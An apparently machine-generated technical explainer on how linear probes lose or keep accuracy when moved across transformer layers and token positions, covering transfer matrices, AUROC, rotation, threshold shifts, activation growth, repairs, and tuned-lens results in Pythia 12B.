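# How probe accuracy changes when a probe is moved across transformer layers and token positions

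## Probes, layers, token positions and the transfer test

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activity to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is favourable or unfavourable. Researchers commonly use probes to find out what a language model encodes about a text, and where. The model has internal activity at every layer for every word of the text, and a probe's weights are fitted to the activity at one of these locations. In a transfer test, the experimenter applies the probe at another location without changing its weights. Its accuracy may stay the same, fall to chance or fall below chance. The pattern of results is evidence about whether the model encodes the property in the same way throughout or changes the encoding across layers and positions.

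### The grid of layers and tokens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The sentence "The film was dull, I hated it." typically makes nine tokens: seven words, a comma and a full stop. In a model with 24 layers, the sentence produces a grid of 225 vectors, with nine columns, one for each token, and 25 rows, one for the embeddings and one for the state after each layer.

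The vectors in a column are successive states of a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. For a single token position, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the vector that enters layer l and F is what the layer computes. The notation hides one thing. Part of each layer is attention, which copies information from the residual stream of one token into that of another, so the addition at the comma also depends on the vectors at "film" and "dull".

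Because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace it, information stays there until a later layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do this by writing the negative of the information they read. Within a model, the vector has the same length at every layer and token position, ranging from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The transfer test depends on this constant length, which allows weights fitted at layer 10 to multiply the vector at layer 20. Only an experiment can show whether those weights still detect the property there.

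Suppose a sentiment probe is applied at layer 12 to the comma in the example. For each sentence, it receives only the vector at that layer and position. The comma's embedding contains nothing about films, so any trace of "dull" must have come through attention in the layers below. The vector can't contain any trace of "hated", which comes after the comma, because tokens in a model that generates text from left to right can't attend to later tokens. A probe at layer 12 on the full stop can draw on the whole sentence.

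Some recent models no longer have a single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese language model, describes an architecture that carries several parallel residual streams and mixes them at every layer:

X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

Here X is a stack of vectors and A, B and C are mixing weights that vary with the input. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to models with several. To move a probe through such a model, an experimenter would first have to decide which stream or combination of streams the probe should read. The mixing alone might then move a concept to where the probe could not read it.

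### What a probe computes

A linear probe turns a vector h into a score:

s = w·h + b

The weight vector w has as many entries as h. The product w·h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and adding the bias b gives the score s. The probe classifies the sentence as positive if s is above zero and negative otherwise. To train the probe, the experimenter collects vectors from one cell of the grid for many labelled sentences and searches for the w and b that best separate the labels. The language model's weights stay fixed. Geometrically, w is a direction. Moving h along w raises the score, and moving h at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged.

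Fitting such classifiers layer by layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image recognition networks. Alain and Bengio trained a separate probe at each layer, using softmax(Wh + b), which extends the formula above to many classes. In ResNet-50, the share of held-out images that the probe misclassified fell almost continuously from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers.

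Alain and Bengio concluded that probe accuracy improves in deeper layers because the network gradually puts the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. Deeper layers can't contain more information about the picture than the input did, since processing adds none. Similarly, a probe may score near chance because the concept is missing from a layer, or because it is present in a form that no single direction captures.

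### Refitting a probe and moving a probe

Most probing papers print a plot like ResNet-50's falling error curve. The experimenter trains a new probe at each layer, tests it on new data at the same layer, and plots the result against depth. If the plot shows accuracy instead of error, each point is the native accuracy at that layer. For a transfer curve, the experimenter trains one probe at one layer, freezes it, and tests it at every layer. Both curves plot accuracy against depth, but each point on the native curve comes from a different weight vector, so a flat native curve is not evidence that the concept keeps one direction through the model.

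The invented example below illustrates the difference, using a model with four layers and two concepts, A and B. Rows show the layer where a probe was trained, columns show the layer where it was tested, and cells give its accuracy.

Concept A:

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | **0.80** | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Layer 2 | 0.78 | **0.90** | 0.91 | 0.89 |
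| Layer 3 | 0.77 | 0.89 | **0.92** | 0.89 |
| Layer 4 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.91 | **0.90** |

Concept B:

| Trained at | Tested at 1 | Tested at 2 | Tested at 3 | Tested at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | **0.80** | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2 | 0.63 | **0.90** | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Layer 3 | 0.51 | 0.70 | **0.92** | 0.69 |
| Layer 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.71 | **0.90** |

The diagonals are identical, so a plot of native accuracy by depth would show the same line for both concepts (0.80, 0.90, 0.92, 0.90). The off-diagonal entries are very different. A probe for A works about equally well at whichever layer it is tested, while a probe for B is useful at its own layer, weak one layer away and close to chance beyond that.

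Each table is a transfer matrix, and each row is a transfer curve. A probe's transfer band is the range of test layers where its accuracy stays within a chosen tolerance of the native accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.05, the layer 2 probe for concept A has a band covering all four layers, while the band of the layer 2 probe for concept B includes only layer 2. The experimenter chooses the tolerance, and a stricter one gives narrower bands. A wide band suggests a shared direction but doesn't prove one.

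Comparing scores down the column separates the effect of moving a probe from the difficulty of reading the concept at the new layer. The layer 2 probe for A scores 0.90 at layer 2 but 0.78 at layer 1. A probe trained at layer 1 scores only 0.80 there, so nearly all of the drop occurs because the concept is harder to read at layer 1. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) used a different baseline. They trained a probe at each layer to predict the model's final output, and in each cell they recorded how much worse the probe did there than at its own training layer. Their cells therefore combine the effect of moving the probe with the difficulty of the new layer.

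A complete matrix of this kind cannot be built for ResNet-50. The number of channels in its vectors changes three times between input and output, so probe weights from one stage do not fit the next.

### Accuracy, AUROC and cosine similarity

Accuracy is the share of examples that a probe labels correctly. Because it depends on the cutoff at zero, it can be misleading once the probe has moved. Suppose a probe gives two favourable reviews scores of 1.2 and 0.4 and two unfavourable ones −0.3 and −0.9, so all four labels are right. At another layer the same probe gives these reviews scores of 3.2, 2.4, 1.7 and 1.1. The reviews are in the same order and just as far apart, but every score is now above zero, so the probe labels every review favourable and accuracy falls to 50%.

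AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

In the example, the AUROC is 1 at both layers. A value of 0.5 is chance, and values below 0.5 mean that the ranking is reversed. An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because reversing the sign of w would make the probe almost perfect. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes trained to tell true from false on simple affirmative statements, which they did nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards. When the probes were tested on negated versions at the same layer as the training, their AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so they ranked false statements above true ones. The experiment changed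 the kind of statement and not the layer, but an AUROC near 0 means the same thing in a transfer matrix.

Cosine similarity compares two probes without running either on any data:

cos(w₁, w₂) = w₁·w₂ / (|w₁| |w₂|)

The cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, random vectors with no preferred direction are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine is typically around 0.016 in size. A cosine of 0.3 between probes from distant layers is therefore far higher than chance would produce, even though the angle between them is about 73 degrees. Cosine similarity does not translate directly into accuracy. If a layer encodes a concept redundantly, two probes can have quite different directions and both classify well.

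### The temporal generalization method

Neuroscientists used transfer matrices before language model researchers did, comparing points in time rather than layers. King and Dehaene (2014) described a method they named temporal generalization in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*. A volunteer sees or hears something while electrodes or magnetic sensors record brain activity. The experimenter trains one classifier at each moment after the stimulus and tests it at every other moment. Training times form the rows of the matrix and test times form the columns.

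King and Dehaene simulated several kinds of brain activity to see what matrix each would produce. When one pattern of activity persists, every classifier works at every moment, so the matrix shows a filled square. When the information passes along a chain of different patterns, each classifier works only around its own training time, so the matrix shows a thin diagonal. A pattern that fades and later returns adds patches away from the diagonal. All of these gave the same diagonal scores, as concepts A and B do above, so an experimenter who only refits the classifier at each moment could not tell these kinds of activity apart.

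Two of their other points matter for language models. They prefer the area under the curve to accuracy, since a classifier tested at a time other than the one it was trained on may put every trial in the same category. They also warn that a matrix can be asymmetric even when the code is stable, because a classifier trained on clean signals and tested on noisy ones does better than one trained on noisy signals and tested on clean ones.

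In *From Thought to Action* (2025), Zhang, Lévy and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 35 skilled typists as they typed sentences they had just memorised, and trained linear decoders for letters, syllables, words and the preceding context. With a separate decoder trained at each moment, a letter could be decoded for about 1.1 seconds around its keystroke, but the decoder trained at the keystroke itself worked for only 280 milliseconds. Words and context were decodable for similar lengths of time, 2.8 and 3 seconds, yet a single decoder worked for 360 milliseconds on words and 780 on context, so how long a feature stays decodable does not determine how long one decoder works for it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a neural code that changes over time lets the brain hold several successive letters at once without interference.

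The diagonal pattern in recordings from outside the skull could also arise if each brain region kept a stable code and activity simply moved from region to region. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (Gadonneix, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern within every 3.2-millimetre-wide electrode array implanted in two patients who were attempting to speak. Movement between regions is therefore hard to defend as the full explanation.

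*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) brought the method to language models by applying it to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. The researchers trained a separate classifier at each word from the subject to the verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In sentences that the network handled correctly, classifiers trained at the words between the subject and the verb worked well at each other's positions, but transfer to and from the subject and the verb was poor. Giulianelli and colleagues inferred that the network encoded the same fact in at least two ways, with a short-lived code around the subject and a longer-lasting one that carries the information forward.

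In a transformer, an experimenter can hold the token fixed and move the probe across layers, or hold the layer fixed and move it along the sentence, whereas the LSTM experiment had only one axis. A matrix covering every pair of cells in the nine-token example would need 225 × 225 = 50,625 entries, which is one reason to work with slices along a single axis. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) includes both kinds of slice for a transformer that solves digit puzzles. Across layers, probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, while those from layers 4 to 7 transferred almost perfectly among themselves, so the matrix has a filled square that begins abruptly at layer 4. Across token positions, the experimenters trained probes at the token that ends the list of clues and applied them, without retraining, to the later tokens where the model writes out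 its solution.

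## Why a probe loses accuracy away from where it was trained

A probe trained at layer l has a weight vector w(l) and a bias b(l). If the experimenter applies it at layer m, at the same token position, its score is

s = w(l)·h(m) + b(l)

When m is later than l, h(m) equals h(l) plus everything the layers in between have added. With F(k) for the output of layer k,

h(m) = h(l) + F(l) + F(l+1) + … + F(m−1)

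and the score becomes

s = [w(l)·h(l) + b(l)] + w(l)·F(l) + … + w(l)·F(m−1)

The bracket is the probe's score at its own layer. Each further term is the distance that one later layer moves the vector along w(l), multiplied by the length of w(l). Layer outputs at right angles to w(l), however large, add nothing to the score.

If the added terms are larger for positive examples than for negative ones, they strengthen the signal, and if they are smaller, they weaken or erase it. If their average over all examples is not zero, they shift the scores up or down overall. If they vary among examples of the same class, they add noise.

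For a probe moved to an earlier layer, the same terms have a minus sign:

s = [w(l)·h(l) + b(l)] − w(l)·F(m) − … − w(l)·F(l−1)

Each token position has its own running total, so no such expansion links the vectors at two positions. A probe moved to another token position can fail for the same reasons as a probe moved to another layer, and also because the signal it detects may be absent there.

### Early signals and late signals

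Suppose layer 5 adds sentiment to the residual stream along some direction, and a probe trained at layer 8 learns that direction. Because the residual stream is a running sum of layer outputs, the signal is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between has erased it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such erasure in a four-layer model. They tracked the output b of one attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer). At each later stage, they computed a·b/|b|², where a is the residual stream, to measure how much of b remained. Like moving a probe, this applies a fixed direction at successive layers. The value was about 1 from when the head wrote its output at layer 0 until the end of layer 1, but fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in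 the opposite direction. When the researchers removed the first head's output from what those heads read, the value stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on their reading that output. A probe for that output would likely have stayed accurate through layer 1 and lost accuracy after the layer 2 attention heads.

Suppose layer 15 is the first to write sentiment, and the experimenter moves a probe from layer 18 back to layer 10. The activations at layer 10 don't include layer 15's output, so they contain no sentiment signal. The moved probe therefore performs at chance, and so would a probe trained at layer 10.

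A probe can work at later layers than the one it was trained on but fail at earlier ones. Often an early layer represents a concept weakly, and later layers add a stronger representation along a new direction. A probe trained at the early layer keeps working at later layers because the signal it uses is still in the residual stream. A probe trained at a later layer puts most of its weight on the new direction, which carries no signal at the early layer.

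### Separation, AUROC and accuracy

To say how much a probe loses, it helps to measure how far apart it places the two classes. The separation D is the distance between the classes' mean scores, in within-class standard deviations. At layer m,

D = w·δ(m) / √(wᵀΣ(m)w)

where δ(m) is the mean vector of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and Σ(m) is the covariance matrix, which records how vectors of the same class vary around their mean. The numerator is the signal along the probe's direction and the denominator is the noise.

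If the scores of both classes follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with equal spread, D fixes the AUROC. Choose units in which the spread is 1. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score then has mean D and variance 1 + 1 = 2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For accuracy, put the cutoff at the midpoint between the two class means. Each mean lies D/2 from the cutoff, so with equally many examples in each class

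accuracy = Φ(D/2)

A probe with D = 3 has an AUROC of 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.93. Inverting the AUROC formula gives D = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which converts a published AUROC into a separation. The conversion becomes useless when the AUROC is very close to 1. At D = 8 the probe misranks about one pair in 130 million, so any realistic test set gives an AUROC of exactly 1, and the experimenter has to compute D from the means and spreads of the scores.

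### Rotation

Rotation is a change in the direction of δ(m), which separates the classes. In a residual stream, this can happen while the component along the old direction stays the same, because later layers add class differences along new directions and δ(m) turns towards them.

When the noise is equal in all directions, the best probe at layer m points along δ(m). A probe at an angle θ to that direction captures only a fraction cos θ of the length of δ(m), but just as much noise as the best probe. The separation therefore falls from D to D·cos θ.

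The table applies this rule to two concepts, whose native separations at the test layer are 3 and 8. One row also shifts all scores by three standard deviations.

| Probe | Separation | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, D = 3 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Cosine 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Cosine 0.5 and a shift of 3 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Cosine 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Native, D = 8 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
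| Cosine 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

At a cosine of 0.3, the moved probe is mediocre for the weaker concept but ranks 96% of pairs correctly for the stronger one. A probe can therefore have an AUROC of 0.96 away from its training layer even when the concept's direction has turned most of the way to a right angle. Two concepts whose directions rotate by the same amount can also have very different transfer curves because one is easier to read.

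The same arithmetic shows how an early probe can lose less accuracy at a late layer than a late probe loses at an early one. Suppose the classes are 3 apart along one direction at layer 10. At layer 20 they are still 3 apart along that direction, and also 6 apart along a perpendicular one. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in both directions at both layers. The best probe at layer 20 combines the two signals and has a separation of √(3² + 6²) = 6.7. Its cosine with the early probe is 3/6.7 = 0.45. At layer 20, the early probe still has a separation of 3 and an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 1.00 for the probe trained there. At layer 10, the late probe has a separation of 3 × 0.45 = 1.3 and an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.98 for the probe trained there. Each probe keeps 45% of the separation available at the layer where it is tested, but the early probe loses little AUROC because a separation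 of 3 is enough to bring AUROC close to its maximum.

The same formula applies when the cosine is negative. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a version of the rule for a probe that tells squares from circles, trained on red shapes and tested on blue ones. The probe's separation of the blue shapes increases with the alignment between the red and blue shape directions. When the alignment is negative, the probe tends to rank blue squares and circles in the wrong order. With a native separation of 3, a cosine of −0.5 gives D = −1.5 and an AUROC of 0.14.

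Real activations are noisier in some directions than others, so the best weight vector is Σ(m)⁻¹δ(m), which gives less weight to noisy directions. Substituting it into the formula for D gives a more general rule, that the share of separation a moved probe keeps is the within-class correlation between its scores and those of the best native probe. Two weight vectors can be nearly perpendicular and still produce highly correlated scores if the activations vary together along both. A small cosine is therefore weaker evidence of failure than the simple rule suggests. Cosines between fitted probes also come out too low because each probe partly fits the noise in its own training examples.

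Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested the cosine rule on probes that detect harmful requests, moving them between models rather than layers. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model and applied it at the same layer of a successor that its developer had trained further on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. In four model families, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30.5 to 35.1 degrees. The cosine rule predicts that the probes keep 82% to 86% of the successor's separation, but they kept 88% to 98%, and AUROC changed by at most 0.011. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions at right angles to the probe's weights, which Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call probe-invisible. The evidence that probes keep more separation than the rule predicts is weak,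 because it rests on four averages and the successors' chat-tuned counterparts showed no consistent excess. The reference probes were also fitted to only 450 prompts, and if they fell short of the best possible probes, that would make the measured share too high.

In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers rotate their input more than late layers do. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed how each of the model's 32 layers transforms a small change in its input vector. They took the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most and the 64 output directions in which those changes emerge, and measured the overlap between the two sets. The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and about 0.016 by chance. It rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to about 0.70 at layer 29. Without the residual connection, it stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, so late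 layers also rotate their input, but their output has less effect relative to the residual stream it is added to.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a different measurement, the ratio of the length of each layer's output to the length of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was steady through the first half of the model, fell sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. In the first half, most layers' outputs pointed against the existing contents of the stream, which suggests erasure. After the middle, the outputs pointed in the same direction as the contents. Both results suggest that probes would transfer better between late layers than between early ones, with a possible break near the output. This is only a prediction, because neither experiment followed the direction of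 a particular concept.

### A shift of the mean

The average outputs of the intervening layers can be far from zero. The average score then changes by w(l) times the sum of those averages, and the probe's cutoff no longer lies between the classes. This change, called a threshold shift, adds the same constant to every score, so the ranking of examples, and therefore AUROC, does not change.

If the shift is t within-class standard deviations, accuracy with balanced classes becomes

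accuracy = ½[Φ(D/2 + t) + Φ(D/2 − t)]

With D = 1.5 and t = 3, almost every positive example is on the correct side of the cutoff and about 99% of the negative examples are on the wrong side, which gives the accuracy of 0.51 in the table. Even if the probe has not rotated, with D = 3, the same shift cuts accuracy from 0.93 to 0.53 and leaves AUROC at 0.98.

Probes moved to new data fail in this way too. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On seven test sets where only 13% to 29% of cases were "ready", the original cutoff classified almost everything as ready. Its accuracy was on average 0.23 below that of the best possible cutoff. Resetting the cutoff with eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap without changing the probe's direction. However, even the best cutoff beat a constant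 answer of "not ready" by at most 0.028, so the AUROC of 0.65 to 0.76 is a better measure of how well these probes separated ready cases from the rest.

A change in writing style had a similar effect in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). In the small model Gemma-2-2B, probes trained on medical statements in textbook prose had an AUROC of 0.73 on that style. On the same facts, they had an AUROC of 0.75 in patient language, 0.67 in clinical notes and 0.72 in colloquial speech. A cutoff tuned on one style did not transfer to the others, even where the probe still ranked the statements well.

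### Growth in vector length

Residual-stream vectors usually get longer with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a reason. If L layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the expected squared length of the sum is L, so its length is about √L. To have much influence on the total, the next layer must add a vector of about that length, which makes the stream longer still.

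Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, report this growth in trained models. Csordás and colleagues also observed rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. They point out that layers read a rescaled copy of the stream, so at the start of training every layer's output has the same expected length, however long the stream has become. Later layers could learn larger weights so that their outputs grow with the stream, but the usual training penalty on large weights discourages this.

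Multiplying all vectors by a factor g turns the score into g(w·h) + b. The class means and the spread grow together, so the separation and AUROC stay the same, but the bias stays fixed, so the cutoff moves relative to the data. Suppose that w·h averages 7.5 for positive examples and 4.5 for negative ones, with a spread of 1, and that the bias puts the cutoff at 6. If the vectors double in length, the averages become 15 and 9 and the spread becomes 2, while the cutoff stays at 6, below both averages. Accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.53, the same as with a shift of three standard deviations. If the average of the two class means had been zero, the cutoff would have been zero too, and doubling the vectors would not have changed the accuracy.

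It is reasonable to treat growth as one factor per layer because vectors at a given layer have similar lengths. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the relative variation in length between inputs is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. But not every direction grows by that factor. If the extra length comes from outputs unrelated to the concept, the vector grows while the signal along w(l) stays the same size. Dividing each vector by its length then shrinks the signal. The noise already present along w(l) shrinks with it, so the classes remain separable, but the cutoff is again in the wrong place.

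A moved probe can score badly because its predictions are on the wrong scale, even after centring. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports on probes that predict numerical properties of images and were moved between two visual styles after each style's mean was subtracted. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The moved probes had an R² of −58.8, although their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.38 in one direction of transfer and 0.53 in the other. Rescaling the probe's output raised R² to 0.16 and 0.31.

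### New variance along the probe's direction

Later layers also write information about things other than the concept, such as the topic or the next word. When some of it falls along w(l), scores within each class spread out. If the new variation is independent of the old, the variances add, so new variation with √3 times the standard deviation of the old doubles the spread. A separation of 3 then becomes 1.5, and AUROC falls to 0.86, the same result as a cosine of 0.5 in the table. The transfer score alone doesn't show whether signal was lost or noise was added, but the numerator and denominator of D do, and both are easy to compute from the same activations.

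A few coordinates of the residual stream can take far larger values than the rest, which researchers call massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, from which the residual connections carry them forward. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they emerge in early layers of small GPT and Pythia models and stay in the stream afterward. When the experimenters removed the residual connections, the large values still appeared but mostly did not spread to later layers.

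Models differ greatly in the size of their largest activations. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), these reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large activations at middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

Even a small weight on a coordinate can ruin a probe if that coordinate varies much more at the test layer than at the training layer. Suppose a coordinate has a spread of 1 at the training layer and the probe gives it a weight of 0.01. It adds a spread of 0.01 to the scores, which is negligible beside their total spread of 1. If the coordinate's spread rises to 1,000 at the test layer, it adds 10. The separation between the classes, relative to the spread of the scores, drops from 3 to 0.3, and AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.58, although the concept's direction has not changed.

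A massive activation harms a probe's accuracy less if it is constant. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* notes that massive activations can dominate a vector's length but add little variance, because they barely change from one input to another. For a probe, they then amount to a shift of the mean. This may seem to conflict with the variance figures from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, but the large values likely occur at only a few tokens and are stable there, which would produce high variance in a sample that mixes token positions but not in a sample from a single position.

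Massive activations also distort comparisons between weight vectors. When Tsatsos calculated cosines between class directions on raw activations, the values for one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. After Tsatsos divided every coordinate by its standard deviation, the cosines averaged 0.82 and varied little.

### Repairs

Some of these losses disappear after a simple correction, and others require a change to the weight vector.

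| Cause | AUROC | Accuracy at the old cutoff | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Falls, possibly below 0.5 | Falls | Learned map between layers |
| Shift of the mean | Unchanged | Can fall to 0.5 | New cutoff, or centring at each layer |
| Growth in length | Unchanged if uniform | Can fall to 0.5 | New cutoff, or standardization at each layer |
| New variance along w(l) | Falls towards 0.5 | Falls | Standardization if a few coordinates are responsible, otherwise a learned map |

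Resetting the cutoff takes only a few labelled examples from the new layer. If the classes are balanced, the median score can serve as the cutoff, so no labels are needed. A new cutoff doesn't change the probe's weights or how it ranks examples, so it can't raise AUROC. If resetting the cutoff restores accuracy, the drop was due to a threshold shift.

Standardization subtracts the layer's mean from each coordinate and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation, using the training layer's statistics to fit the probe and the test layer's to apply it. This removes shifts in the mean and growth in scale without labels. It can also raise AUROC, because it shrinks coordinates whose variance has grown sharply. In the example above, it brings the separation back to about 3. Because it treats each coordinate separately, it doesn't correct for rotation or for noise spread thinly over thousands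 of coordinates.

Standardization can lower accuracy if the class balance changes. Suppose the class means are D = 3 standard deviations apart and 90% of the test examples are positive. The overall mean is then close to the positive class mean, so subtracting it leaves the positive examples on average only 0.3 standard deviations above the cutoff. Accuracy is 0.66, compared with 0.93 without centring. In a test across layers, the experimenter can avoid this by computing the means at both layers from the same balanced texts.

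A learned map changes the direction as well. The experimenter runs unlabelled text through the model and fits a matrix A and a vector c so that A·h(m) + c comes as close as possible to h(l). Applying the old probe to the mapped vector gives

s = w(l)·(A·h(m) + c) + b(l) = (Aᵀw(l))·h(m) + (w(l)·c + b(l))

The result is a linear probe at layer m with the weight vector Aᵀw(l). Lee and Kondor show that if two representations differ exactly by an invertible linear map, a probe adjusted this way gives every input the same score as before. Their theorem concerns the final layers of models with identical outputs. A linear map between two layers of one model is only approximate, because layers are not linear and may erase information. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues uses such maps from each layer to the last. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, A has nearly 17 million entries, so fitting it takes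 far more text than fitting a probe.

If a probe succeeds at layer m with a learned map, that is evidence that a linear probe can detect the concept there, which training a new probe at layer m would also show. Unlike success with the original weights, it is not evidence that the concept's direction stayed the same.

The experimenter can also calculate a map between layers from the model's own derivatives. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a method that averages, over many texts, how a small change in the vector at an early layer v alters the vector at a later layer t. If J is this average matrix and w(t) is the weight vector of a probe trained at layer t, then Jᵀw(t) gives the corresponding weights at layer v. The result is the direction in which a change at layer v most strongly alters the later score. That direction may not be the best predictor of the label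 at layer v, since a layer can contain information that has little effect on later layers. The method also has problems when the layers are far apart. Fernando and Guitchounts found that, across all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of small changes are concentrated in about seven of 4,096 directions. Probes for many different concepts, carried back through the whole model, would probably lie mostly along the same few directions.

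## Measured transfer between layers

### The tuned lens in Pythia 12B

An early transfer matrix for a large language model came out of work on the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's developing guess about the next token from its middle layers. The tuned lens is a repair of the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A language model ends with an unembedding matrix W, which turns the last residual-stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the vector at an earlier layer:

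LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h)·W

LayerNorm is the model's own step for rescaling every vector to a standard size. Each column of W works like the weight vector of a probe for one token, fitted at the model's output. The logit lens is therefore a transfer test that applies 50,000 or more such probes to every earlier layer.

The logit lens often fails. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the most recent input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. In most of that model's layers, its average predictions diverged from the model's average final predictions by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times larger.

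Belrose and colleagues described two problems with applying the unembedding matrix to vectors from early layers. The first is that the outputs of later layers may not average to zero, in which case an early vector lacks a constant that the unembedding matrix relies on. The second, which they called representational drift, is that a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers. As evidence of drift, they found that the covariance matrices of the activations became less similar as the distance between layers grew. But covariance summarises all the variation at a layer, so it can change while the direction for a particular concept stays the same.

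The tuned lens has a correction for each problem, a vector b(l) for the missing constant and a square matrix A(l) for the drift:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A(l)·h + b(l))

For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained A(l) and b(l) to make the resulting predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. The target was the model's output, not the true next token, so training did not reward the lens for finding information that the model's predictions don't reflect.

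Belrose and colleagues then moved each lens to every other layer of Pythia 12B and scored it on all token positions of ordinary text. The score was the transfer penalty, the rise in cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) compared with the lens's error at its own training layer. Penalties were low overall, especially between nearby layers. To compare the penalties with drift, they flattened each layer's covariance matrix into a list of numbers and took the cosine between lists. The rank correlation (Spearman) between penalty and covariance similarity was −0.78. This fits the idea that lenses fail because the activations drift, but both quantities also depend on the distance between layers, which alone would produce a correlation.

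The matrix is asymmetric. Layer 4 introduces two coordinates with extremely high variance. Penalties were higher when a lens was trained at a layer with these outliers (layer 5 onwards) and tested at a layer without them than in the reverse case. The exploding-coordinate example in the previous section would suggest the opposite, since that probe failed where the variance was new.

The choice of baseline would produce some of this asymmetry even without outliers. Write L(l, m) for the error of a lens trained at layer l and tested at layer m. The penalty splits into two parts:

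P(l, m) = L(l, m) − L(l, l) = [L(m, m) − L(l, l)] + [L(l, m) − L(m, m)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the layers, and the second is the error added by moving the lens. Native error falls with depth, so the first bracket is positive when a lens moves to an earlier layer and negative when it moves to a later one. Suppose the native error is 4 at layer 3 and 3 at layer 15, and moving a lens adds no error. The penalty is then +1 from layer 15 to layer 3 and −1 in the other direction. Every layer with the outliers comes after every layer without them, so the penalties alone can't separate the effect of the outliers from that of depth.

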